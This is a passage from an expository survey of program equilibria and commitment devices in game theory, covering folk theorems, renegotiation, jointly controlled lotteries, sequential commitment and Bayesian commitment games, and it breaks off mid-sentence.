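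But the players still have to agree on the rule, and player 1 might want one that turns clashes into slot 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. To reduce it, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable improvements, which may depend on the opponent's program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed procedure picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players must use the same procedure, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, since they can achieve any result under any procedure by adjusting their sets.

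Their main theorem gives each player a floor, the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the scheduling game, with shared randomisation between slots, the efficient outcomes run from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so each player's floor is 1. Suppose renegotiation would otherwise leave both with 0. Each player can add to their acceptable set all outcomes that give the other player exactly 1 and themselves at least 1. The two additions overlap at (1, 1), the payoffs of slot 3.

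Player 1 risks little by this addition, because it offers player 2 no more than player 2's floor. If player 1 also offered outcomes worth 2 to player 2, player 2 would have a reason to remove slot 1 from the other set and hold out for them. The sets must be able to depend on the opponent's program, because with a fixed set the procedure might pick (1, 1) against an opponent who would have accepted an outcome better for player 1.

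### What the guarantee leaves open

In the scheduling game, the floor is half of what each player would get from a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that further rounds of renegotiation need not help much. Each player may believe that the other will make a large concession in the last round, and so offer only tiny improvements until then. The outcome then improves every round but still ends barely above the floor.

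The floor does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is 0 for each player, less than the 1 that each can secure by defecting. It is 0 because the outcome in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates is efficient and gives player 2 a payoff of 0, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Programs that renegotiate may still turn mutual defection into mutual cooperation if their rules or sets allow it, but the theorem does not guarantee this or give a reason to choose (3, 3) over (13/3, 1).

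The assumption about punishment is also demanding, because the players must be certain that it holds and Tennenholtz's program violates it. If player 1 adds a renegotiation procedure to that program, the text changes, and an opponent with the original program will punish player 1. The result therefore does not apply to players who think they may face exact-match programs like those that produced so many equilibria. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which plausible conditions would violate their assumptions. They also assume that programs can verify from the text whether an opponent follows the renegotiation template, so the players still need a common format even if their demands differ.

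### Programs that pay for their computing time

Renegotiating programs run each other's defaults, which Tennenholtz's language without loops does not allow. Several authors have proved folk theorems for richer languages. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) proves one for games in which everyone knows the payoffs. Players submit contracts written in a formal language, and each contract can refer to the code numbers of the other players' contracts. These contracts can also define functions that no computer program can compute.

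Lance Fortnow, then at Northwestern University, allowed any computable program, including those that never halt. His *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), a working paper that appeared in conference proceedings in 2009, discounts payoffs for running time. In its two-player model, a player whose program takes t steps receives the usual payoff multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. All payoffs in the base game must be zero or more, so that delay never benefits anyone. A player whose program never outputs an action gets 0. If only one program halts, its player gets the highest payoff that its action could have yielded, discounted for time.

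The equilibrium program first checks whether the opponent's text has the agreed form. If it does, the program plays its part in the target. If not, it simulates the opponent's program to find its action, then plays the reply that minimizes the opponent's payoff. A deviator could submit a program that never halts, or one that simulates the punisher and so starts an endless regress, but the deviator would then get 0, so Fortnow doesn't need to forbid such programs.

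He suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that rate, two programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma after a million steps earn their players 2.999997 each. A deviator gets at most 1, so the equilibrium holds as long as 3δᵗ exceeds 1, which is true for up to about 1.1 trillion steps.

Fortnow's folk theorem covers every game with non-negative payoffs in which each player can get more than the punishment payoff. For any individually rational target and any margin ε, there is a δ close enough to 1 that some equilibrium comes within ε of the target payoffs. The target may require a shared coin, which the players create by putting random strings into their programs.

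The punishment can be harsher than Tennenholtz's. Fortnow's players may choose a program at random, but the program itself must be deterministic, so the punisher can find out the deviator's action before replying. The deviator gets at most

max over a₁ of min over a₂ of u₁(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are single actions. (The formula that Fortnow prints for the punishment payoff has the deviator reply to the punisher, but in his proof the punisher replies to the deviator.) In matching pennies this is 0, whereas the minimax value is one half. A player in Tennenholtz's model can guarantee one half with a constant program that tosses a coin after the texts have been read. Fortnow's programs cannot toss that coin, and so an agreement under which one player wins nine times in ten becomes sustainable.

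Penalizing running time also removes some equilibria. At (13/3, 1), player 2 gets exactly the punishment payoff, but only after the program has compared the texts. A program that defects at once would yield almost the same payoff with less delay, so player 2 would switch. Player 1 can prevent this by defecting with probability 0.65 instead of ⅔, which changes the payoffs to 4.3 and 1.05 and gives player 2 a reason to wait for the comparison. Fortnow's proof uses the same kind of adjustment, which is why the theorem guarantees payoffs near the target rather than equal to it.

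If a player can never get more than the punishment payoff, no such concession is possible. Fortnow gives the following example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The row player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by playing Up and can never get more. If the column player always plays Right and the row player plays Up with probability 2/3, the payoffs are (1, 3), which Tennenholtz's program sustains. With discounting, delay lowers the row player's payoff, so the row player acts immediately instead of spending time reading the other program. But a row player who acts immediately cannot punish. The column player therefore switches to Left, which is better for the column player whenever the row player plays Up, so no equilibrium comes close to (1, 3).

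Fortnow also applies the method to a game with infinitely many actions, in which two players each name an integer. The player with the higher number gets 100, and if the numbers are equal, each player gets 50. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player can always do better by naming a large enough number. When payoffs are discounted for computing time, both players can submit a program that names 1 if the opponent's text has the agreed form, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program and names an integer one higher than its output. A player who deviates either loses or never finishes, and gets 0 in both cases. If both players keep to the program, each gets 50, minus a small discount for the time spent reading the other's text.

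## Conditional commitment devices and their complete folk theorem

Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out payoffs that players can reach only with a shared coin flip. Fortnow's theorem includes them, but only approximately. Kalai and colleagues prove a complete result for two players. They show that in any finite game, every payoff pair that is individually rational and feasible with correlation is exactly the payoff of some equilibrium. Their players choose "commitment devices" instead of programs. A device is anything a player chooses before the game that fixes the player's action as a function of the opponent's device. A program that reads the other program is one example, as are a lawyer, an advertisement and a contract.

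### Device spaces

A device space for a two-player game consists of a set D₁ of devices for player 1, a set D₂ for player 2, and a rule that assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices:

R(d₁, d₂) = (a₁, a₂).

Kalai and colleagues call R the joint response function. If we hold d₁ fixed and vary d₂, the first action in R(d₁, d₂) shows how d₁ responds to each of player 2's devices. The players choose their devices simultaneously, and player i receives uᵢ(R(d₁, d₂)). This is an ordinary game with devices in place of actions, and a commitment-device equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Players may also randomize over devices.

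With programs, one has to show that every pair halts and outputs actions. A device space requires no such proof because its definition includes R, which can be any function from pairs of devices to pairs of actions.

The definition excludes some promises that sound reasonable. For example, two shops cannot each promise to undercut the other's final price by $50, because no two prices satisfy both promises and R would have no value for that pair of devices. A well-defined advertisement consists of a posted price p and a rule h that applies to the other shop's *posted* price, so the shops sell at h₁(p₂) and h₂(p₁). Kalai and colleagues suggest that the newspaper, or some legal body, should check that accepted advertisements lead to definite prices.

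Such advertisements can benefit sellers at customers' expense. If both shops post the monopoly price and promise to match any lower posted price, a shop that posts less wins no customers from its rival, which then sells at the same price. Kalai and colleagues cite two 1986 papers, one by Kalai and Satterthwaite and one by Salop, in which match-the-competitor clauses make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

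*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 version of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, compares the device space to John Harsanyi's treatment of private information. Harsanyi replaced an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs with a single set of "types" for each player. The device space similarly replaces Nigel Howard's infinite levels of responses to responses with a single set of devices for each player.

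### Responding to actions after all

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) keeps the older idea of responding to the opponent's action, and adds a rule for cases where the players' responses are consistent with no combination of actions or with several. Each player submits a function from the other player's actions to their own. A combination of actions is consistent if each action is the prescribed response to the other. If one consistent combination is at least as good for every player as all the others, the players carry it out. Otherwise they are in "disagreement", and each gets the worst payoff in the game.

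In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who promise to match each other's action cooperate, since both prefer that to mutual defection. This settles the choice between coherent outcomes, which van der Hoek and colleagues had left open. Neither player can gain by submitting a different function, because a player who matches never cooperates with a defector.

This approach requires a harsh penalty that the base game may not contain. If one player matches and the other does the opposite, no combination of actions is consistent and both get 0. No pair of actions in the running Prisoner's Dilemma gives 0 to both players, so somebody must be able to impose that outcome. With four or more players, the penalty becomes too powerful. Bastianello and Ismail observe that the players can then sustain every combination of actions in equilibrium, however bad it is for one of them, because they can choose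 functions such that any single deviation causes disagreement. The devices of Kalai and colleagues need no such penalty, since every pair of devices leads to actions in the base game.

### The option not to commit

A device space does not by itself protect the players. If each had only one device, and these two devices made Row cooperate and Column defect, Row would get 0 in equilibrium for lack of any alternative. Kalai and colleagues therefore concentrate on *voluntary* device spaces, in which a player can ignore the devices and play the base game. For every action in the base game, the player must have a neutral device with two properties:

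1. It plays that action whatever device the opponent chooses.
2. The opponent's devices respond in the same way to all of the player's neutral devices.

Under the second property, an opposing device can respond to the fact that a player has made no commitment, but not to the action that player is about to take.

Together, these properties guarantee each player at least the minimax value in every equilibrium. Suppose Column chooses a device, perhaps at random. Column's action then has the same probabilities whichever neutral device Row chooses, so Row can play a best reply to those probabilities. By definition, this gives Row at least the minimax value. Every equilibrium of a voluntary space therefore has individually rational payoffs, and it remains to show that such a space can reach all of them.

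Kalai and colleagues illustrate voluntariness with a divorce settlement, in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive and the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Either spouse may hire a lawyer, who may be tough or flexible, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. A spouse may also appear alone and choose either action. With the payoffs of the running example, the game has the following table:

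| Row's choice | Column: flexible lawyer | Column: tough lawyer | Column: alone, cooperates | Column: alone, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Alone, cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alone, defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column hires a flexible lawyer, Row gets 3 by doing the same and at most 1 otherwise. Against each of Column's other choices, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good for Row as any alternative. Hiring one is therefore weakly dominant, and it is an equilibrium for both spouses to do so. It is also an equilibrium for both to hire tough lawyers, or for both to appear alone and defect.

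A flexible lawyer behaves much like CliqueBot, except that the lawyers recognise each other by type, so differences in wording do not prevent cooperation. The flexible lawyer is aggressive even towards an unrepresented spouse who cooperates, because treating unrepresented cooperators better than unrepresented defectors would require knowing an action that is supposed to be private.

This example is easy because a single pair of actions gives both spouses a good result and a single action serves as punishment. Some other games lack such a pair, such a punishment, or both.

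### Payoffs that need a shared coin

In fight-or-relinquish, each player gets 2 if both fight and 0 if neither does. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each player's minimax value is 2, and no pair of actions gives both players more than 2.

Suppose each player relinquishes independently with probability p. Each then expects

2(1 − p)² + 10p(1 − p) = 2 + 6p − 8p².

This is largest at p = 3/8, where it equals 25/8, or 3.125. Unequal probabilities do not help, since the player who relinquishes more often gets less than 25/8. At p = 3/8, both players fight with probability 25/64 and both relinquish with probability 9/64. Exactly one of them fights in the remaining 30/64 of cases, and only then do they share the full 10. If a shared coin decides who relinquishes, exactly one player always fights, and each player's expected payoff is 5.

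The same loss can occur in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the temptation payoff is large enough. If T were 10 instead of 5 in the running example, the players could expect 5 each by using a shared coin to decide who defects. They could expect at most 11/3 each by randomising independently, with each cooperating with probability 2/3.

In repeated play the players would take turns, but they play this game only once. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium does not help either. There, an outside device draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player which one to take, and the players then decide whether to follow the advice. In fight-or-relinquish, a player told to relinquish always does better by fighting, since the opponent's action will not change. The only correlated equilibrium payoffs are therefore (2, 2). With commitment devices, the players can reach (5, 5) because a player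 who switches devices also changes the opponent's response.

### Punishments that need a hidden coin

Kalai and colleagues' devices each output a single action, whereas Tennenholtz's programs output a mixed strategy. This is a problem when a punishment has to be unpredictable. In Kalai and colleagues' next example, the players can fight in either of two styles. The row player, a trend setter, prefers their styles to differ, and the column player, a copier, prefers them to match.

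| Trend setter | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier: relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Style B | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can limit the other's payoff to 2, but only by using both styles with equal probability. If the copier always punished with style A, the trend setter would choose style B and get 3.

The copier could choose at random between a device that punishes with style A and one that punishes with style B. However, the trend setter's device responds to the copier's device, so it might detect which of the two it faces and choose the other style. The trend setter would then get 3 every time. An agreement worth (5, 5) would still hold, because 5 is more than 3, but the trend setter could gain by breaking one worth (2.5, 7.5).

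One way around this is for a player to choose a device that punishes any opposing device that tries to exploit the punishment. Kalai and colleagues take a simpler approach and build a device space in which no device can respond to the opponent's punishing action.

### The complete device space

In their construction, each device has three parts, written (x, r, s):

- x names a correlated strategy, that is, a probability for each pair of actions in the base game. Instead of naming one, the player may enter the symbol ⊥, which means opting out.
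- r is a number between 0 and 1.
- s is a fall-back action.

The joint response function is

R((x₁, r₁, s₁), (x₂, r₂, s₂)) = f(x₁, {r₁ + r₂}) if x₁ = x₂ ≠ ⊥, and (s₁, s₂) otherwise.

Here {r₁ + r₂} is the fractional part of the sum, and the function f maps it to a pair of actions. To define f, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each pair in a fixed order, with lengths equal to the pairs' probabilities under x. The function returns the pair whose segment contains the fraction.

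For example, suppose both players of fight-or-relinquish name the strategy in which Row alone fights with probability one half and otherwise Column alone fights. If "Row fights" comes first in the order, it occupies the interval from 0 to 0.5. If Row submits r₁ = 0.7 and Column submits r₂ = 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and its fractional part is 0.3, so Row fights and Column relinquishes.

For any individually rational target, each player's equilibrium strategy is to name the target, draw r uniformly from the interval, and draw s from the mixed strategy that holds the opponent to the minimax value. Each player makes these draws independently, before submitting the device. There are two kinds of deviation to check.

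A player who still names the target cannot influence the lottery by choosing a particular number. Suppose Row submits r₁ = 0.7. Column's number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval. Adding 0.7 to it and dropping the whole-number part is like turning a wheel by a fixed amount after a fair spin, so the result is still equally likely to fall anywhere. The same holds for every r₁, so Row's choice changes neither the target's probabilities nor Row's expected payoff.

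Row might instead name a different correlated strategy or opt out. The named strategies then do not match, and both devices play their fall-back actions. Column drew its fall-back action at random from the minimax punishment, and Row must choose its own without knowing which action Column drew. Row's expected payoff is therefore at most the minimax value, and the target already gives Row at least that much.

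In the game with fighting styles, this makes the agreement worth (2.5, 7.5) stable. The players name a strategy in which, with probability ¾, the trend setter relinquishes and the copier fights, and with probability ¼ they reverse roles. If the trend setter names anything else, the copier fights in a random style and the trend setter's expected payoff is at most 2.

The space is voluntary because a player who wants to play action s without a commitment can submit (⊥, 0, s). The opponent's device then plays its own fall-back action, whatever s is. Kalai and colleagues call the space *complete* because the same set of devices works for all targets. For each target, the players only need to agree on what to write in the first part.

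In this equilibrium, neither player has a positive reason to draw their number uniformly, because every number is equally good for a player when the other draws uniformly. But if Row expected Column to submit 0.6 in the example above, Row could submit 0.5. The fractional part would then be 0.1, and Row would be certain to fight alone and get 10. Column prevents this by drawing uniformly, and Row protects itself in the same way.

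### Lotteries that neither player controls

The combined draw is a jointly controlled lottery, which Kalai and colleagues take from Manuel Blum's work on coin flipping by telephone and from Aumann and Michael Maschler. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) gives its simplest form. Each party supplies one random bit, and the result depends on whether the two bits are equal. If either bit is fair, the result is fair, even if an adversary chooses the other.

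This fails when the players' coins are biased. If Row's coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and Column always submits heads, the two match 60 per cent of the time instead of half. Solan and colleagues show how to correct for a known bias by using many tosses. Suppose both coins have that 60 per cent bias. The mechanism keeps a running total, adding −0.16 for two heads, 0.24 for one head and one tail, and −0.36 for two tails. If Row tosses honestly, Column cannot push the total up or down on average, because the average step is 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0 if Column always submits heads and 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × (−0.36) = 0 if Column always submits tails.

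The mechanism stops when the squares of the steps add up to a preset amount. The total is then approximately normally distributed, so the players can divide the number line into segments with whatever probabilities they want. With enough tosses, they can approximate any target distribution as closely as they like, even if one of them cheats. Each device could contain a long list of tosses instead of a single number, so the players in Kalai and colleagues' model would not need perfectly uniform draws to get very close to the target.

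### The two sets of payoffs compared

Kalai and colleagues' devices achieve more than Tennenholtz's programs, even though the programs can output mixed strategies and the devices cannot, because the players choose them differently. Tennenholtz considers equilibria in which each player submits one particular program, so all randomisation happens afterwards, separately for each player. Kalai and colleagues let the players draw their devices at random, and the devices then combine the two draws to create a shared coin.

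The table gives the highest payoff that both players can expect at once, for the games above.

| Game | Independent randomisation | Shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 10 | 3.667 | 5 |
| Fight-or-relinquish | 3.125 | 5 |
| Game with fighting styles | about 3.137 | 5 |

Kalai and colleagues also give 3⅛ as the first figure for the last game, but the players can do slightly better. Suppose the trend setter relinquishes with probability 0.41 and otherwise uses style A, while the copier relinquishes with probability 0.33 and otherwise uses style B. When both fight, the trend setter gets 3 and the copier gets 1, which makes up for the trend setter relinquishing more often. Each expects about 3.137, so the correction is small and the comparison with 5 still holds.

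Tennenholtz's programs can carry out a mixed punishment without special precautions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that randomising in one's head before choosing a device may be less demanding than building a device that randomises. Their precautions also matter if the devices are written as programs, because a program that can read the opponent's whole text can read r and s and could compute its own number to fit. The agreed program would have to accept only texts in which the number is written out in full, much as Fortnow's programs check that the opponent's text has the agreed form. It would also need some way to hide the punishment.

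### How many devices the players need

The complete space contains infinitely many devices, since x and r can take a continuum of values, but a finite version is enough for most purposes. Kalai and colleagues choose a whole number n and allow only correlated strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, with r drawn from 1/n, 2/n, and so on up to 1. Every individually rational strategy of this kind is then an equilibrium outcome, by nearly the same proof. In a game with two actions for each player, n = 2 gives each player 44 devices, which are enough for the fair coin in fight-or-relinquish. With n = 100, each player has about 35 million. No one has to list them, because the time to compute the devices' responses grows only as a power of the number of digits in n.

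An exact folk theorem with finitely many devices is rarely possible. For games with rational payoffs, Kalai and colleagues prove that a finite voluntary space can reach every feasible and individually rational payoff pair only if those pairs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. They do, for example, if each player's only choice is whether to give the other a gift that doesn't reduce the giver's own payoff. Each player's payoff can then be anything from zero to the full value of the gift, regardless of the other's.

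The Prisoner's Dilemma fails the test. Its region of payoffs has a slanted edge from (4⅓, 1) to (3, 3), along which one player can gain only if the other loses. To reach a point on this edge, the players must use devices that never lead to an outcome off the line through it. With only those devices, the game is zero-sum once we rescale the payoffs, so it has only one equilibrium payoff. A finite device space contains only finitely many such sets of devices, so it can reach only finitely many of the infinitely many points on the edge.

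### More players, and contracts with a lottery

Kalai and colleagues treat two players for simplicity but state that their method extends to any number. After a deviation, the punishing players can correlate their actions through a joint lottery, which lowers the minimum payoff that individual rationality requires. In the earlier game in which player 1 hides a coin from two searchers, searchers who choose boxes independently can hold player 1's payoff to no less than ¾. If they use a joint lottery to pick the same box, they find the coin half the time and hold player 1 to ½. The n-player theorem therefore includes payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem excludes, because both the agreement and the punishment can use a joint lottery.

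For a practical version, they consider two people who both want an indivisible item, such as custody of a child. Each may insist or yield. If only one insists, that person gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, both get 0. If they randomise independently and have equal expected payoffs, each can expect at most 1.25.

The two could sign a contract under which a mediator tosses a coin, but they don't need a mediator. Each can submit a contract along with a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first person insists and the second yields. If they differ, the two swap roles. A person who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability then has an expected payoff of 2.5, whatever the other submits.

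The envelope has to stay sealed because someone who saw the other's number first could choose the result. Kalai and colleagues point out that cryptography can replace the envelope. Each person openly submits a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract depends on whether the two integers have the same number of factors. Under current assumptions, no one else can find the factors in practice, but the integer's creator can easily reveal them later. This would suit programs that read each other's text, since the integer could appear in the text without revealing how many factors it has.

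### Who supplies the devices

Kalai and colleagues present their devices as mathematical constructs and leave aside whether people would find them natural. They also ask where the devices come from. If an outside body provides them, designing them is a problem in what economists call implementation theory. If the players create them, they also need a common language for describing their commitments.

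According to Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, some economists restrict the contracts that players may offer, to avoid an endless chain of contracts that refer to one another, whereas Peters and Szentes allow every conditional contract that can be written in a finite text. Both approaches require players to reveal their commitments and be bound by them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different implementations may be incompatible.

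Partial commitment devices do not seem to be a good substitute. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Renou and colleagues study players who can rule out some of their own actions beforehand but cannot make binding agreements. These players can reach many outcomes they otherwise could not, but the outcomes are generally inefficient, and committing step by step does not add any more.

The players also have to settle on the same agreement. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Without communication, they are unlikely to pick the same contract. Kalai and colleagues expect them to succeed if they can talk, even if the talk isn't binding, as people do in practice. The complete device space makes this harder in one respect, because it offers a continuum of agreements and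 the players punish each other if they name different ones. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kalai and colleagues mention that one might prefer a smaller device space that produces only efficient outcomes or only fair ones.

### Negotiation in rounds

Xiong (2018) takes up that suggestion in *Commitment Design*, a draft marked as preliminary and incomplete. In the paper, a planner wants an efficient outcome but does not know which game the players will play. The planner can only set the procedure by which the players make commitments, and punish anyone who breaks one.

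Xiong's procedure imitates international negotiations, such as the eighteen rounds of talks before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In each of at most K rounds, the players announce in a fixed order the strategies they are willing to commit to, then vote in the same order. If all accept, the announced strategies become binding and the game is played. If anyone refuses, the announcements lapse and the next round begins. If the last round fails, they play the game without commitments.

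Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with a single round of negotiation, in which Row moves first and Column sees the move. If the negotiation fails, both will defect and get 1. If Row announces cooperation and Column announces defection, Row will vote no, because Row would get 0 rather than 1. Column therefore answers cooperation with cooperation, both vote yes, and each gets 3. If Row announced defection, Row could get no more than 1, since Column would veto any result that gave Column 0, so Row announces cooperation.

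The general proof compares K rounds with K − 1. Any player can veto everything in the first round, so nobody does worse with the extra round. Suppose K − 1 rounds would lead to an inefficient outcome, and pick another that everyone prefers. If all players but the last have announced their parts in it, the last player can complete it, and everyone will vote for it. The last player may have an even better announcement, but everyone must vote for that too. Working backwards through the announcements, Xiong shows that every player does strictly better with the extra round. A game with finitely many outcomes allows only finitely many such improvements, so one more round than there are outcomes is always enough to reach an efficient outcome.

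This argument requires that whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, all the others are too. Under that condition, every subgame perfect equilibrium is efficient. A subgame perfect equilibrium is one in which the players' plans remain in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, so it contains no empty threats. Without the condition, Xiong proves only that at least one such equilibrium is efficient.

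*Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2017) obtained an efficient result for two players who commit to their moves in a prescribed order, but the result fails for four players. Xiong's procedure works for any number of players, apparently because a commitment takes effect only if everyone has approved the whole set of commitments.

Xiong contrasts this with the folk theorem, which allows inefficient equilibria as well as efficient ones. The comparison slightly overstates the negotiation procedure's advantage. The procedure covers games in which players move in turn and see earlier moves, so the usual Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous moves requires a modified version. In one modification, the planner punishes everyone if they fail to agree. In another, the last vote is simultaneous and the commitments take effect unless all players reject them, but this guarantees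 only that some equilibrium is efficient. Both versions remove a player's option of playing the base game unobserved, which Kalai and colleagues were careful to preserve.

Xiong also measures efficiency among outcomes that do not involve a lottery. In fight-or-relinquish, mutual fighting therefore counts as efficient, because no other pair of actions is better for both players. It gives each of them 2, although a shared coin flip would give each 5 on average. An efficient outcome may also favour one side. In Xiong's example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about boxing or a concert, whoever commits first gets the event they prefer.

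*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) also uses repeated votes, but its players commit to small changes in the payoffs instead of whole strategies. After each step, the modified game must still have an equilibrium that is worse for every player than the agreed target. If a player deviates from the plan, the others vote to stop and play that equilibrium. If nobody does, the steps continue until the target is a Nash equilibrium, which the players can play without any further threat.

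## Commitment when players hold private information

The folk theorems for programs and devices assume that every player knows what each outcome is worth to the others. But a buyer may not know the seller's costs, and a government may not know how strong a rival's army is. Game theorists model such situations as Bayesian games. Chance first assigns each player a type, which stands for whatever that player alone knows. All the players know how likely each combination of types is, but each sees only their own type. A strategy specifies an action for each type the player might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player of any type can gain by changing only their own strategy.

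### Devices that carry information

Kalai and colleagues give an example in which commitment devices replace communication. A treasure lies in one of three places, each equally likely. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is where they live. Nobody lives at the third. The players cannot talk. Each goes to one place, and they get the treasure only if both go where it is, because it takes two people to dig it up.

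Without devices, they succeed at most two times in three. If the treasure isn't at player 1's home, player 1 has to guess between the other two places. Player 1 therefore reaches it with probability at most 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and the players can't meet there more often than that. They achieve 2/3 if each stays at home when the treasure is there and otherwise goes to the other's home. This plan fails when the treasure is at the third place, because the players then swap homes.

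Suppose instead that each player has two devices. The stubborn device sends its owner home, whatever the other player chooses. The flexible device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one if it is not. If the treasure is at player 1's home, player 1's device is stubborn and player 2's is flexible, so both go there. If it is at the third place, both devices are flexible, so both players go there. They always succeed, so neither can gain by deviating. Each player's choice of device reveals whether the treasure is at that player's home, and the other player's device responds to that choice.

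### Bluffing

The treasure hunters have no reason to mislead each other, but players with conflicting interests may. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts a model of war by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Country 1 proposes a division of a territory worth 1, and country 2 either accepts or goes to war. The winner takes the whole territory, but fighting lowers both countries' payoffs. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong.

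Suppose country 2 wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 1 thinks country 2 is strong with probability 0.25. War is then worth 0.2 to a weak country 2 and 0.6 to a strong one. If country 1 offers 0.6, country 2 always accepts and country 1 keeps 0.4. If country 1 offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and gets 0.2 from war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.65. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war, although both would prefer to divide the 0.2 that the war wastes.

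If the countries agreed on a division that reflects strength, with 0.3 for a weak country 2 and 0.7 for a strong one, a weak country 2 would claim to be strong. An agreement is *incentive compatible* if no player can gain by posing as a different type. A division that always avoids war meets this condition only if country 2 gets the same share whatever its strength.

An agreement must also be *interim individually rational*. At the interim stage, when players know their own types but not the others', each player must expect at least as high a payoff from the agreement as from a best reply to the harshest punishment available. The punishers can base the punishment on their own types, but they must punish every type of the deviator in the same way because they don't know the deviator's type.

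In the example, a strong country 2 can guarantee itself 0.6 by fighting. Country 1 can guarantee itself an expected ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.5 by demanding the whole territory. No division that always avoids war is both incentive compatible and acceptable to both countries. Incentive compatibility would require country 2 to get the same share whether it is strong or weak, and a strong country 2 would accept no less than 0.6. That would leave country 1 with at most 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it can guarantee itself.

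Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, shows that if players commit after learning their types, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible payoffs that are incentive compatible and interim individually rational. A single commitment game can produce all of them. Kalai and colleagues had left open whether players commit before or after learning their types. Incentive compatibility remains a constraint because a device responds only to the other player's device, not to that player's type, so a weak country can imitate a strong one by choosing the same device.

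Commitment can therefore reduce the risk of war in this example but not eliminate it. Suppose that when country 2 claims to be strong, it gets 0.6 with probability 0.6, and otherwise there is a war. If country 2 is weak and bluffs, it expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, so it will tell the truth if the agreement gives it 0.44 for that. Country 1 then expects exactly 0.5. If the risk of war were any smaller, a weak country 2 would need more than 0.44 to admit weakness, and country 1 would get less than 0.5.

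*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a well-known case of the same conflict in trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, bargaining cannot always be both efficient and incentive compatible.

Private information also weakens the parallel between commitment and repeated play. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* compares the two in a class of games where players' types are independent and no player's payoff depends on another player's type. Players can match every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game by cooperating in the one-shot game after learning their types. The reverse does not hold, because the repeated game may have no Nash equilibrium.

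Forges's later seminar paper, *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (2016), considers players who talk before signing a contract and may still reject it after talking. This adds the requirement that a player still be willing to sign after learning something from the conversation.

### Contracts that refer to one another by number

Celik and Peters count Forges among the economists who restrict the contracts that players may use. Peters and Szentes let players use any contract written in a formal language with arithmetic. They illustrate the problem of self-reference with tax law. Pennsylvania exempts workers who live in another state from its state tax if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. A law that exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally would not count, because Pennsylvania would then have no reason to exempt anyone in return. The other state must exempt residents of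 states that have a reciprocal law, so the definition of a reciprocal law contains the term it defines.

One could add a "reciprocal contract" to the permitted contracts and stipulate that two states that choose it will exempt each other. Peters and Szentes object that this restricts the contracts to get the desired result. The reciprocal contract would also need new terms whenever the players had different roles or the right action depended on private information.

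They show that their language already contains such contracts. Gödel coding assigns a different whole number to every text, and a contract specifies an action for each number that the other player's contract might have. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players need a contract that prescribes cooperation only if the other contract has the same number. A player cannot just write the contract's own number into its text, because that changes the text and therefore usually the number.

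The solution is to start with a template that has a blank, x:

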